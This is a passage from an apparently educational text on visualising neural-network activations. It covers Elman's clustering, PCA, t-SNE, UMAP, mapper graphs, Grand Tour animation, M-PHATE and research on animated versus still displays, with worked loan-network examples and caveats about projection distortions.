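Jeffrey Elman made some of the earliest displays of this kind between 1989 and 1991. Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. The network received each of the 29 words as an arbitrary code with no information about grammar or meaning. After training, he ran the text through the network again and saved the 150 hidden activations at every word, which gave more than 27,000 vectors. He then averaged the vectors for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The clustering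 repeatedly joins the two closest vectors or groups until everything is in a single tree.

The tree's two main branches were nouns and verbs. The verbs were grouped by whether they take an object. The nouns split into living and non-living things, with smaller branches for humans, animals, food and things that break.

The hidden activations also depend on the preceding words, so Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging alone might produce these classes. Nouns tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman then clustered all the vectors without averaging them. No vector ended up in another word's branch, and the numerical results indicated the same tree.

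This makes averaging a less likely cause, but the preceding words may still explain part of the tree. In another test, Elman replaced "man" with "zog", a word the network had never seen, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. He took this as a sign that the network expects something like "man" in those contexts. But the network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's position must have come from its context. This is close to Plate's worry. Clustering the activations of an untrained copy of the network would have helped show how much of the tree was due to training.

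A tree doesn't show how the network moves from one state to the next. To see these movements, Elman (1991) studied a network with 70 hidden units that had learned longer sentences with relative clauses. He used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The directions are the eigenvectors of the vectors' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

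For the four applicants in the first section's loan table, the first component is 0.66h − 0.75g, which captures 71% of the variance. Measured from the average, their positions along it are:

| Activation vector (h, g) | Decision | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | Refused | 1.74 |
| (0, 3) | Approved | −2.40 |
| (3, 4) | Approved | −1.17 |
| (3, 0) | Refused | 1.83 |

PCA did not use the decisions, but the two groups are on opposite sides of zero. The drawing also loses information, since the two refused applicants are 1.41 apart in the original space and only 0.09 apart on the line.

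Elman plotted the network's position after each word and joined the points into a path. The second component helped mark whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and met at the main verb, after which the network no longer needed the information. In a plot of components 1 and 11, relative clauses repeated the path of a simple sentence in a slightly shifted position, but this pattern became unreliable after about three levels of nesting.

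The nesting would not have been visible in a plot of only the first two components, the default in most software. Searching through other pairs is also risky, because 70 components give 2,415 pairs, and a few may show an attractive pattern by chance. Elman's result is more convincing than one striking plot because all sentences with the same grammatical form followed the same pattern.

A real pattern in the activations may still not affect the output. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) clustered the hidden activations of a similar network and found that they held information about the whole sequence so far. According to Elman, the same team's later work showed that such networks also keep distinctions that the task doesn't require.

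### Why a flat drawing must distort

If a layer has four units and each of four inputs activates a different one with a value of 1, the activation vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and every pair is the same distance apart. Three of them fit on a plane as an equilateral triangle, but the fourth can't be placed at the same distance from the others, because the only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is just 0.58 times the length of a side from each. If the four points are placed on the corners of a square instead, the diagonals are 1.41 times the length of the sides. Two pairs of inputs then look less similar than the other four, although all six pairs of activation vectors are equally far apart.

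No algorithm can always preserve every distance between activation vectors when it projects them onto a plane. In a layer with 768 units, up to 769 vectors can all be the same distance from each other, but on a plane only three points can. Projection methods therefore differ in which properties of the vectors they preserve.

### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

PCA keeps as much variance as a flat view can. *t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) concentrates on keeping close neighbours together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it as an improvement on an earlier method that crowded too many points into the centre of the map. It first converts the distances between the original vectors x into similarities:

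p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−|x_i − x_k|² / 2σ_i²)

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of vectors. The user chooses a setting called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. The program adjusts each σ_i to match it, so σ_i is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. For the points y in the drawing, the similarities are

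q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

Starting from an initial layout, often a random one, the program moves the points by gradient descent to reduce

C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij ln(p_ij / q_ij)

This formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the two kinds of error very differently. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the drawing gives it q = 0.01, its term is 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. With the two values swapped, the term is −0.02. Separating true neighbours therefore increases the divergence sharply. Placing distant points together increases it mainly because all the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less similarity for the true neighbours.

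The formula for q reduces crowding by stretching longer distances. Before normalisation, two vectors 3 units apart have a similarity of exp(−4.5) = 0.011 when σ = 1. To get the same value from 1/(1 + distance²), their projected points must be 9.4 units apart.

*UMAP* (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018, begins by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours. The strength of a link, w, depends on distance relative to the other neighbours. The program then arranges the points so that the corresponding strengths in the drawing, v, match as well as possible:

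C = Σ [w ln(w/v) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

The second term directly penalises drawing unlinked points close together. Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman found in 2021 that much of UMAP's apparent advantage over t-SNE in preserving large-scale structure came from the starting positions, because common UMAP software began with an informative layout and t-SNE software with a random one.

The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* compares PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on two linked rings in three-dimensional space. PCA gives a faithful flat view, but the rings overlap. UMAP and t-SNE make it easier to see that there are two rings, but not that they are linked. The post then applies the methods to the starting vectors of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, before any layer has processed them. A tuft at the edge of the PCA drawing consisted of numbers. UMAP and t-SNE arranged the tokens for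 recent years along a narrow curve, while PCA scattered them more. The groups of number tokens were closer together under t-SNE than under UMAP, so the distance between those groups is unreliable.

### Clusters in trained networks

Projections can reveal unlabelled properties of the data. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) used t-SNE to project the activation vectors of 2,000 test images at a time. It measured how well the projections separated the classes with the *neighbourhood hit*, the share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belong to its class, averaged over all points.

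For handwritten digits, the last hidden layer of a simple network had a neighbourhood hit of 98% after training. But it was already 84% before training, with random weights, and the raw pixels reached 89%. Neat clusters in a trained network may therefore come mostly from the data. Elman's tree lacked this comparison with an untrained network. The effect of training was clearer for photographs of house numbers, where the score rose from 21% to 67%. In the first hidden layer of the trained network, it was only 53%.

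The house numbers also formed two clusters for each digit. Rauber and colleagues found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. They suspected that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the photographs into images of edges, which look similar in both cases. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for the simple network and 0.7 for a convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared. The edge filter may have improved accuracy in some other way, but the projection did lead to a specific idea they could test.

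The same technique can plot units instead of inputs. Rauber and colleagues set the distance between two units to 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations, and arranged the units with multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve long distances as well as short ones. Units that helped to recognise the digit 8 were scattered before training and close together afterwards. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, two units with exactly opposite activations end up in the same place. Displays that arrange units like areas of a brain also need a measure of similarity.

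Projections work for text and tabular networks as well as image networks, though a photograph is quick to inspect when someone clicks on a point. The Embedding Projector, a browser tool that Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google released in 2016, accepts any list of vectors with labels. It offers PCA and t-SNE, and lets users define an axis between two groups of points, for example from negative words to positive ones. Selecting a point lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, so users can check whether points that look close in the projection are also close there.

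Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and colleagues used projections to study word meanings in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). They collected Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, saved BERT's vector for that word in each sentence, and plotted the vectors with UMAP. The vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for the German article, the verb, and the singular of "dice".

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" also tests, without relying on the drawing, whether the vectors separate word senses. It averages BERT's vectors for each known sense of a word and assigns each new use to the sense with the nearest average. This rule scored 71.1 on a standard test of word senses, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The improvement is much smaller than the picture suggests, perhaps because many senses are closer in meaning than the German article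 "die" and a gaming die.

### Graphs of clusters

Some tools find clusters in the original space before drawing anything. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, replaced the points with a graph, using a method called mapper. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the length of every activation vector.
2. Divide the range of lengths into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, cluster the vectors by their distances in the original space.
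4. Draw each cluster as a node, and connect two nodes if they share a vector.

In the loan table, the vectors (0, 3) and (3, 0) have length 3, (4, 1) has length 4.1, and (3, 4) has length 5. Suppose the intervals are 2.5 to 4.5 and 4 to 5.5, and vectors less than 2 apart form a cluster. The first interval then has the clusters {(3, 0), (4, 1)} and {(0, 3)}, and the second has {(4, 1)} and {(3, 4)}. Only the two clusters that contain (4, 1) are connected, so the refused applicants are linked and each approved applicant is separate.

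With thousands of vectors, the nodes form chains, branches and loops. Rathore and colleagues worked with an expert in language processing to apply the method to BERT's activations for 81,857 tokens. In one layer, prepositions split into a branch for time and a branch for place, with the word "in" in both. In the last layer, "me" and "my" formed separate branches, but one cluster of "my" also contained the "me" from "I was riding on me bike", where it is dialect for "my". Spelling alone would have put that token in the "me" branch, so its position is good evidence that context affects the activations.

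The graphs can show structure that projections miss. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one graph split into a branch for animal legs and a branch for human faces. Rathore and colleagues marked the same vectors in t-SNE and UMAP drawings and found them scattered. PCA of the selected vectors did separate the branches, though some separation was expected because the clustering had already divided them. A fairer test used the 86,000 vectors in the surrounding region, and the branches still formed distinct clusters.

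The result depends on the number of intervals, their overlap and the distance used for clustering. The paper's BERT examples come from graphs with several combinations of these settings. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that users could adjust the settings until they see what they want, and that the stability of the graphs needs more study. Their method compares vectors only if they have similar lengths, so two vectors with the same direction but very different lengths can't be in the same cluster.

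*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) describes a more recent method that avoids choosing a single clustering distance. It increases a threshold ε from zero and joins any two vectors whose distance is at most ε. For the loan vectors, using ordinary distance, the two refused applicants merge at ε = 1.41, and all the vectors merge at 3.16. The long interval without a merge suggests that the refused applicants form a real group. The method applies persistent homology, which tracks the shape of a set of points at every scale. In the form that *HOLE* uses, it gives essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, a tree-building method of the general kind that Elman used.

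HOLE shows the merges as a flow diagram, where each band represents a group and bands join as ε increases. It can also show the vectors on a PCA plot and outline the clusters found in the original space, so an outline can correctly group points that the plot separates.

Athreya and Rosen applied it to a version of BERT that had been fine-tuned to label names of people, organisations and places. In a small sample of tokens, the last layer's activations formed compact clusters by label. One would expect such clusters just before the output of a model trained on those labels.

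They measured the clusters in an image transformer more carefully, with 200 photographs from ten classes. *Homogeneity*, the share of photographs in the cluster that holds the most photographs of their class, rose from about 0.05 in the early and middle layers to 0.87 in the last. *Purity*, the share that belong to the most common class in their cluster, was above 0.95 throughout, but this was uninformative in the early layers because almost every photograph was a cluster of its own.

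HOLE highlights the scale ε that best matches the known class labels, which it chooses by maximising 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. This rule is reasonable for comparing layers, but a user looking for unknown groups would need another one.

### Sizes, gaps and oversized dimensions

A large cluster in a t-SNE drawing may be no more varied than a small one. If the vectors in one group are typically 1 unit apart and those in another are 10 apart, the program uses a σ about ten times as large for the second group, which gives both groups similar values of p and makes them about the same size in the drawing. The gaps between clusters are also hard to interpret, because values of p for distant pairs are close to zero whether the vectors are 50 or 500 units apart.

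Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson demonstrated these problems in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016). They also found that a low perplexity can produce clumps from random noise, and that the same data can look very different at different perplexities. UMAP has similar settings for the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points. With either method, a different random start can move whole clusters.

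Language models add a problem that comes from the activations themselves. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that between one and three dimensions often dominate measures of similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2. For example, suppose two vectors have 768 entries. One entry is 100 in both, and the other 767 are unrelated numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The cosine between the vectors is about

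100² / (100² + 767) = 0.93

so they look almost identical although 767 of their 768 entries have nothing in common. Ordinary distance has a different weakness. If the large entry is 50 for one token and 150 for another, it adds 10,000 to the squared distance, while all the other entries together add about 1,500. A projection would then mostly show the value of one dimension.

This also affects HOLE, which uses cosine distance by default, because one entry can dominate a vector's direction. Athreya and Rosen argue, reasonably, that direction carries most of a vector's meaning and that ordinary distances become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. TopoAct is vulnerable too, since a very large entry largely determines a vector's length.

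The usual solution is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel's results support standardising, since they found that the dimensions that dominate similarity are often not the ones that matter most for the model's behaviour. HOLE also offers the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the dimensions' variances and correlations.

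### Checking a projection

One can measure how well a drawing preserves neighbours. For each vector, a program finds the k nearest vectors in the original space and the k nearest points in the drawing, and calculates

preservation = average share of the original k neighbours that are still among the k nearest

If three of a vector's ten nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest in the drawing, its share is 0.3. This is far better than chance, since a random drawing of 2,000 points would average about 0.005, but seven of the ten neighbours shown are wrong. Colouring each point by its share shows which parts of the drawing are less reliable. Two related measures, trustworthiness and continuity, penalise false neighbours and missing neighbours respectively, with larger penalties for neighbours that have moved further in the ranking.

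The neighbourhood hit compares the plot with the class labels, so a plot that exaggerated the gaps between classes would score higher even though it was less accurate. Rauber and colleagues recommend checking the quality of each region separately and ignoring regions that the projection preserves badly.

A projection can preserve neighbours well but still distort distances. On the loan network's first component, every applicant has the correct nearest neighbour, counting a tie as correct. But the distance between the refused applicants shrinks from 1.41 to 0.09, and the distance between the approved ones shrinks from 3.16 to 1.23.

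Plotting the same vectors with several perplexities and random starts helps to identify patterns that depend on one setting. A cluster that appears in every plot is less likely to be an artefact of the layout. But every plot uses the same distances between the original vectors, so a dimension on a much larger scale than the others could produce the same misleading cluster each time.

The strongest checks use the original space, as the test of word senses and Elman's clustering of individual vectors did. An analyst who notices a cluster in a projection can compare distances within and between the groups, or train a probe on some of the inputs and test it on the rest. The test inputs should be new, because an analyst who selects two groups for being far apart will find them far apart in the same data. If the points already have labels that the projection didn't use, a close match between clusters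 and labels is hard to explain as a distortion. Weak separation is less informative, because classes that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the original space.

### Projecting the rows of a table

The units of a table's columns affect its projection, as they did gradient ascent. Suppose loan applicant A has four debts and earns £30,000, B has four debts and earns £31,000, and C has no debts and earns £30,100. If the bank records income in pounds, A is 1,000 units from B and about 100 from C, so C is closer. If income is in tens of thousands of pounds, A is 0.1 from B and about 4 from C, so B is closer. Standardising the columns removes this effect here too, but it also gives an unimportant column the same spread as an important one.

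Programs often represent a categorical column such as "region" as a separate column for each region, containing 1 if the applicant lives there and 0 otherwise. Any two applicants from different regions then differ in two of these columns, which adds 2 to their squared distance however similar the regions are. A t-SNE plot of the rows may contain one cluster per region for this reason alone.

Drawing activations instead of the original rows avoids some of these problems, because the network's weights have already combined the columns. But hidden units have scales too. Suppose we multiply h by 10 and reduce its weight in the risk score from 0.5 to 0.05. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the first principal component is now almost entirely h. It captures 99% of the variance instead of 71%, yet it separates some applicants less well. The approved applicant with the original vector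 (3, 4) and the refused one with (3, 0) used to be 3 apart along the first component. They are now 0.2 apart on a line about 40 units long.

Standardising the units would make the two drawings identical. It would also enlarge a unit that hardly varies, so random fluctuations in its activation could affect the picture as much as h does. To explain the score, one could instead draw each unit's contribution to it, here 0.5h and −g, which rescaling h doesn't change. A deeper network would require an attribution method to estimate these contributions.

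For tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a plot of activation vectors should show only new rows, coloured by their true classes, and use the same labelled table for all of them. The labelled rows could form neat clusters simply because their vectors contain the supplied labels.

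## Animation of activations

A projection is a still picture, usually of a trained network. An animation changes over time, and its designer has to decide what that time represents. There are four common choices.

| Time stands for | What changes between frames | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | The network's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Layers | How far an input has travelled through the network | Yes | Yes |
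| Tokens read in order | How much of the text the network has read | Yes | Only if the columns are readings in order |
| A turning viewpoint | Only the angle of the drawing | Yes | Yes |

Training is perhaps the most natural subject to animate, since it happens over time. Wickham, Cook and Hofmann recommend showing how a statistical model was fitted as well as the result, and use neural networks as one of their examples.

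Elman's paths through a sentence were a static version of the third choice. Reading order makes sense for his recurrent network and for GPT-2, where a token's activations never depend on later tokens. In BERT, activations can depend on later tokens, so revealing them word by word would suggest an order that the network doesn't follow. Table rows suit this kind of animation even less. The loan network scores each applicant separately, so an animation that ran through the rows would mostly show how the file was sorted.

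### The Grand Tour

The Grand Tour is a way of looking at high-dimensional data from a smoothly changing angle. Daniel Asimov introduced it in 1985, and Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, applied it to activations. At time t, the program draws an activation vector at

position = Σ_i a_i p_i(t)

where a_i is the activation of unit i, and p_i(t) is the point on the screen that currently represents unit i alone with an activation of 1. The program rotates these points smoothly, so that viewers eventually see the data from every angle.

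Suppose a layer has three units, and two inputs produce the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 4). A plot of the first two units shows both inputs at (3, 1). If the program turns the view by 30 degrees towards the third unit, the horizontal position becomes 0.87a₁ + 0.5a₃. The inputs move to 2.6 and 4.6, so the viewer can see that they differ.

The view can also stay still while the data change. If it stops at 30 degrees and a training step raises a point's third activation by 1, the point moves 0.5 to the right, whatever the other points do. In a t-SNE drawing, the same change could move the point differently, because each point's position depends on all the others. But a fixed view can hide some changes. In the first view of the example, the third activation could double without moving any point. If the view turns during training, a point could move because of the turn or the training, so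 it is better to change the view and the data separately.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, which they trained for 99 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The loss flattened out around epochs 14 and 21 before falling again. In a fixed linear view of the ten output probabilities, the 1s clearly move to their own corner at epoch 14 and the 7s move to theirs at epoch 21, which explains the changes in the loss. In t-SNE and UMAP drawings of the same epochs, all the points move and the important change is hard to find. The network began to settle around epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different pictures for epochs 30, 31 and 32.

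A separate loss curve for each digit also shows what happened to the 1s and 7s, but Li and colleagues point out that one has to know in advance to split the loss by class.

Positions in a linear view also have a simple meaning. If three classes are at the corners of a triangle, an input that the network gives a 50% probability of belonging to each of two classes falls halfway along the edge between them. In a clothing classifier, most sandals, sneakers and ankle boots were near the edges, so the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the middle of their triangle, so the network sometimes confused all three.

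Animating from one layer to the next is harder. Suppose a layer multiplies every activation by −1, so that (4, 1) becomes (−4, −1). If the animation blends the two positions, every input passes through (0, 0) at the same moment. The whole dataset seems to collapse and reappear, although the layer has only turned it by half a circle. To avoid this, Li and colleagues split each layer's weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

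A = U Σ Vᵀ

They then choose matching viewpoints before and after the layer, which hides the rotations and leaves only the stretch visible. This let them trace the clothing network's separation of shoes from other items back to layer 5.

All these tests used small image classifiers with ten classes, but the method only needs activation vectors, so it would also work for sentences or loan applicants. It is harder to use on large layers, because a random two-dimensional projection of n dimensions typically shrinks distances to about √(2/n) of their real length. That is 0.45 for ten outputs and 0.05 for a 768-number vector in BERT, where a group that stands out in only a few directions would rarely be visible. Li and colleagues suggest first reducing a large layer to a few dimensions with a nonlinear method and then touring the result. This would bring back some of the unexplained jumps, which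 PCA would avoid as long as every frame used the same components. Another option is a guided tour, which moves between selected views instead of random ones, as *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) does for several layers of image networks.

### Training in one still picture

Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) replaced the animation with a single drawing in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*. In their method, M-PHATE, each point represents a unit at one epoch, so a unit recorded at 300 epochs becomes 300 points.

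The program first runs a sample of inputs through the network at each epoch. For unit i at epoch τ, it collects the activations in a list T(τ, i) and standardises them, so that differences in the units' scales don't affect the drawing. The program then links the points with these strengths:

- same epoch, units i and j: exp(−(|T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)| / σ)^α)
- same unit, epochs τ and υ: exp(−|T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)|² / ε²)
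- different unit and different epoch: 0

Here σ and ε set how quickly a link weakens with distance, and α sets how sharp the cut-off is. The program turns the strengths into the probabilities P of a random walk from point to point. Two points count as similar if walks that start from them are likely to end up in the same places after t steps:

distance(a, b) = |log Pᵗ(a) − log Pᵗ(b)|

Finally, it arranges the points on a plane to preserve these distances as well as possible. Colouring them by epoch shows the direction of training.

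Gigante and colleagues drew a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units over 300 epochs. The units made large jumps at first and smaller ones later, and units that responded to the same digit gradually came together. They then measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours the drawing preserved:

| Method | Neighbours in the same epoch | Same unit at other epochs |
|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 26% | 95% |
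| Ordinary t-SNE | 6% | 96% |

The drawing is therefore reliable for following one unit through training, though t-SNE was also reliable by this measure. It is much less reliable for showing which units resemble each other at a given epoch, where it loses about three in four of the original neighbours.

The most interesting use was on networks that learned five tasks one after another, which often makes them forget the earlier ones. In the worst-performing runs, the units' arrangement collapsed each time the task changed. Gigante and colleagues grouped the units into clusters before and after each change, and report a correlation of 0.94 between cluster stability and lower final loss. But the nine runs covered three settings of very different difficulty, which probably explains much of the correlation. In the easiest setting, the run with the most stable clusters had the highest loss.

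In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) extended the method to recurrent networks by adding a point for every step of the input sequence. They tested it on simulated systems, recordings from neurons and measurements of human movement. It would be more awkward to apply to text, because it compares units at the same step in every sequence, and the fifth word may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

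### A network with two columns

If a table has only two columns, a network's activations can be plotted against them directly, without a projection. TensorFlow Playground, a free web page that Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) introduce in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, does this for every unit in a small network. The user chooses a pattern of blue and orange points, adds layers and units, and presses play. Each hidden unit appears as a small square with the two columns as its axes, and the colour at each point shows the unit's output for those values. A larger square shows the network's output. The colours change as training adjusts the weights.

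For the loan network, the square for h would be the coloured grid of debts and income from the first section. The animation would show the line beyond which h is zero turning and sliding into place during training. Each frame shows the whole function within the range of the axes, so it leaves out no applicants in that range. If the data had more columns, each square would vary two of them and have to fix the others at particular values.

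Even a simple display like this can mislead. The lines between units represent weights, as *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) notes, but Scientific American's *Unveiling the Hidden Layers of Deep Learning* describes thicker lines as a sign that a unit is more confident in its prediction. A large weight only means that one unit strongly affects another, and the network may still be wrong or unsure.

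### Animating a text network

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics*, Nie, Healey and colleagues present TNNVis, a tool for visualising networks that process text. Their main example is a network that reads a word of up to 27 characters and predicts its part of speech. TNNVis colours units red for positive activations and blue for negative ones, and keeps them in fixed positions to make the animation less tiring to follow. Nie and colleagues considered showing many small copies of the network side by side, but only a few would have fitted on the screen.

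One animation feeds the same word to versions of the network from different stages of training. Another shows the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. A third uses time in a way that the table above leaves out. It adds one word per frame and displays each unit's average activation so far:

m_n = m_{n−1} + (a_n − m_{n−1}) / n

where a_n is the activation for the nth word. Nie and colleagues tried this with 100 nouns in one network and 100 verbs in another. The colours fluctuated for the first 30 to 50 words and then settled, which the experts working with them took as a sign that the network responds to each class in a stable way.

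A running average usually settles even when the activations vary widely, so a stable display doesn't show that a unit responds consistently. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for half the nouns and 10 for the rest, in random order. Its average approaches 5, a value the unit never produces, and the 51st noun can move that average by only about 0.1. Colouring each unit by how much its activation varies would show whether its response is consistent.

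Transformer Explainer, which Aeree Cho and colleagues released in 2024, runs a small version of GPT-2 in the user's browser. The user types a sentence and can follow the calculation layer by layer, from the tokens' starting vectors through attention and the MLPs to the probabilities for the next token. The tool shows how a transformer makes one prediction, but doesn't show training.

### Does motion help?

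Barbara Tversky, Julie Bauer Morrison and Mireille Bétrancourt reviewed experiments on animated and still graphics in *Animation: Can It Facilitate?* (2002), and the results were not encouraging for animation. Where animation seemed to help people learn, it was usually interactive or contained information that the still version lacked, so the benefit may not have come from motion. They also suggested that many animations are too complex or too fast for people to perceive accurately.

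Later experiments on charts found that the usefulness of animation depends on the task. In 2007, Jeffrey Heer and George Robertson ran two controlled experiments in which people followed objects or estimated changes in their values as one chart changed into another. Smooth animation significantly improved performance on some transitions. A year later, Robertson and other colleagues compared an animated chart of trends with two still versions, one that overlaid all the trends and one that gave each trend its own small chart. When people analysed the data themselves, both still versions were significantly faster than the animation, and the small charts were also more accurate. In presentations, the animation was the fastest and people enjoyed it, but they made many errors.

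Daniel Archambault, Helen Purchase and Bruno Pinaud found a similar trade-off in 2010 with diagrams of changing networks of nodes and links. People completed every task faster with small multiples (a series of still pictures side by side), but they made fewer errors with animation when identifying nodes or links that appeared at the same time. Li and colleagues cite this experiment and the 2002 review when they say there is no general agreement on which format is better.

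Those experiments measured what people learned or how well they read a display, but the evaluations of two recent tools for teaching neural networks mostly collected opinions. In *CNN EXPLAINER*, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) describe a web page that animates a small image classifier, for example by sliding a square across a picture to show how a convolution works. Before designing it, they interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people, mostly students, who had already learned about convolutional networks. The answers helped them decide what to build but are not evidence that the tool works.

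For the evaluation, 16 other students used the finished page in sessions of about 50 minutes and rated the animations higher than any other feature. But the students didn't say they understood convolution until they had also read the notes or looked at the formula, and one said the animation alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues suspect animation mainly helps people check an idea they have already formed, and say a controlled experiment is needed to test this. They mention earlier research on animating computer algorithms, which found that animation doesn't automatically improve learning but may encourage students to predict the next step, which does help.

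In May 2026, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) presented *NeuroViz*, a tool that trains small networks on tables such as the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each flower. Green pulses travel forward through the network with the activations, and red pulses travel back with the corrections. Each weight changes when its red pulse arrives, so users can see the order of events within a training step. They had 31 graduate students rate NeuroViz and six other tools on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100:

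| Tool | Average usability |
|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.9 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 |

The difference between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground was not statistically significant, and more students named Playground as the most effective tool (12 against 10). Transformer Explainer's scores are harder to compare because they came from a separate round of data collection. Sharma and Rawassizadeh also report that 73% of the students who gave a clear answer (19 of 26) said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks. Those 19 were 61% of all 31 students.

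The study can't isolate the effect of motion, because the tools teach different things and differ in many other ways. The students had already taken courses on neural networks, spent only five to seven minutes with each tool, and weren't tested on what they had learned. Their ratings may not reflect how much they learned, since people in Robertson's experiment enjoyed the animated trends but still made many mistakes.

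### Comparing moments that are far apart

Animation is at its weakest when someone wants to compare a unit early and late in training. Suppose that at epoch 10 the loan network's first unit computes max(0, d), and by epoch 90 it has reached its final form, max(0, 2d − i − 1):

| Row | Epoch 10 | Epoch 90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d=4, i=3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| d=1, i=5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| d=5, i=6 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
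| d=2, i=0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Someone watching an animation has to remember four shades of colour while 80 more frames go by. If the change is gradual, even the largest is only 0.025 per frame, too little to notice. A real layer has hundreds of units, more than anyone could remember.

The table solves the problem by showing both moments side by side with the difference between them. TNNVis has a mode that does the same for a whole network. The user saves the activations at two moments, and the tool colours every unit and connection by the difference. Keeping the original values visible also helps, because a difference of 0 could mean that the unit stayed at 4 or that it was inactive both times. Comparing a single input isn't enough, since the activation for the first applicant is 4 at both epochs although the unit has started to use income. If the unit's scale has changed, the activations need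 standardising before the subtraction, as in M-PHATE.

M-PHATE also puts both moments in one picture, so a viewer can see whether a unit has moved far from its earlier state. It can't show that the unit now takes income into account. To see that, the viewer still needs the activations themselves or, if the data has only two columns, a pair of Playground's coloured squares.

Motion can still help with a smaller part of the task, matching points between two epochs. In a projection with hundreds of points, two still pictures don't show which points correspond. A short transition directly from epoch 10 to epoch 90, with the viewpoint fixed, lets the viewer follow a few of them. This is close to what Heer and Robertson tested, and the viewer has to remember a position for a second or two instead of for 80 frames.

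## Displays built on an analogy

Some displays look like something familiar, such as a brain scan, a map or a landscape, and use relations within that form to represent relations in the network. On the Activation Atlas's map, for example, nearness represents similarity between activation vectors. Readers can draw conclusions quickly from a familiar form, but some of those conclusions may be false for the network.

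### What makes an analogy sound

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, describes an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain (the base) to the domain it explains (the target). She distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they drop attributes such as the sun's yellow colour and keep relations such as "revolves around".

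Analogies don't keep every relation. When the solar system is used to explain the atom, the sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over. This is because mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and motion, where changing one affects the others. Gentner calls the preference for such systems the systematicity principle. She uses the term "mere appearance" for a match that explains very little because the two things share attributes but no relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun.

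A sound analogy for the loan network's unit h = max(0, 2d − i − 1) is a pair of scales. The left pan holds two weights for every debt, and the right pan holds one for every 10,000 of income plus one that is always there. A pointer shows how much heavier the left pan is, and reads zero if it isn't heavier. For the applicant with four debts and an income of 30,000 (i = 3), the pans hold 8 and 4 weights, so the pointer shows 4, which is the unit's activation. Nothing in a picture of an empty wallet changes by 2 for each debt and by 1 for each 10,000 of income, although the picture looks more relevant to loans.

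Even this analogy can mislead, because the scales suggest that the pointer affects the decision, which is false in the version of the network where the score is −g. In *Analogy*, an overview of later research, Gentner (2025) stresses that inferences from an analogy may be wrong. People need to check that these inferences are consistent with the mapping and with what is known about the target, and sometimes that they are relevant to the goal.

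The overview also reports that surface likeness strongly affects which analogies come to mind. In one experiment, people had to argue persuasively about a situation that was analogous to a film they had seen. 70% used the film when the two were also alike on the surface, and 30% did when they weren't. This may help explain why the brain is a popular model for displays of neural networks, whose units are called neurons.

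### Topographic activation maps

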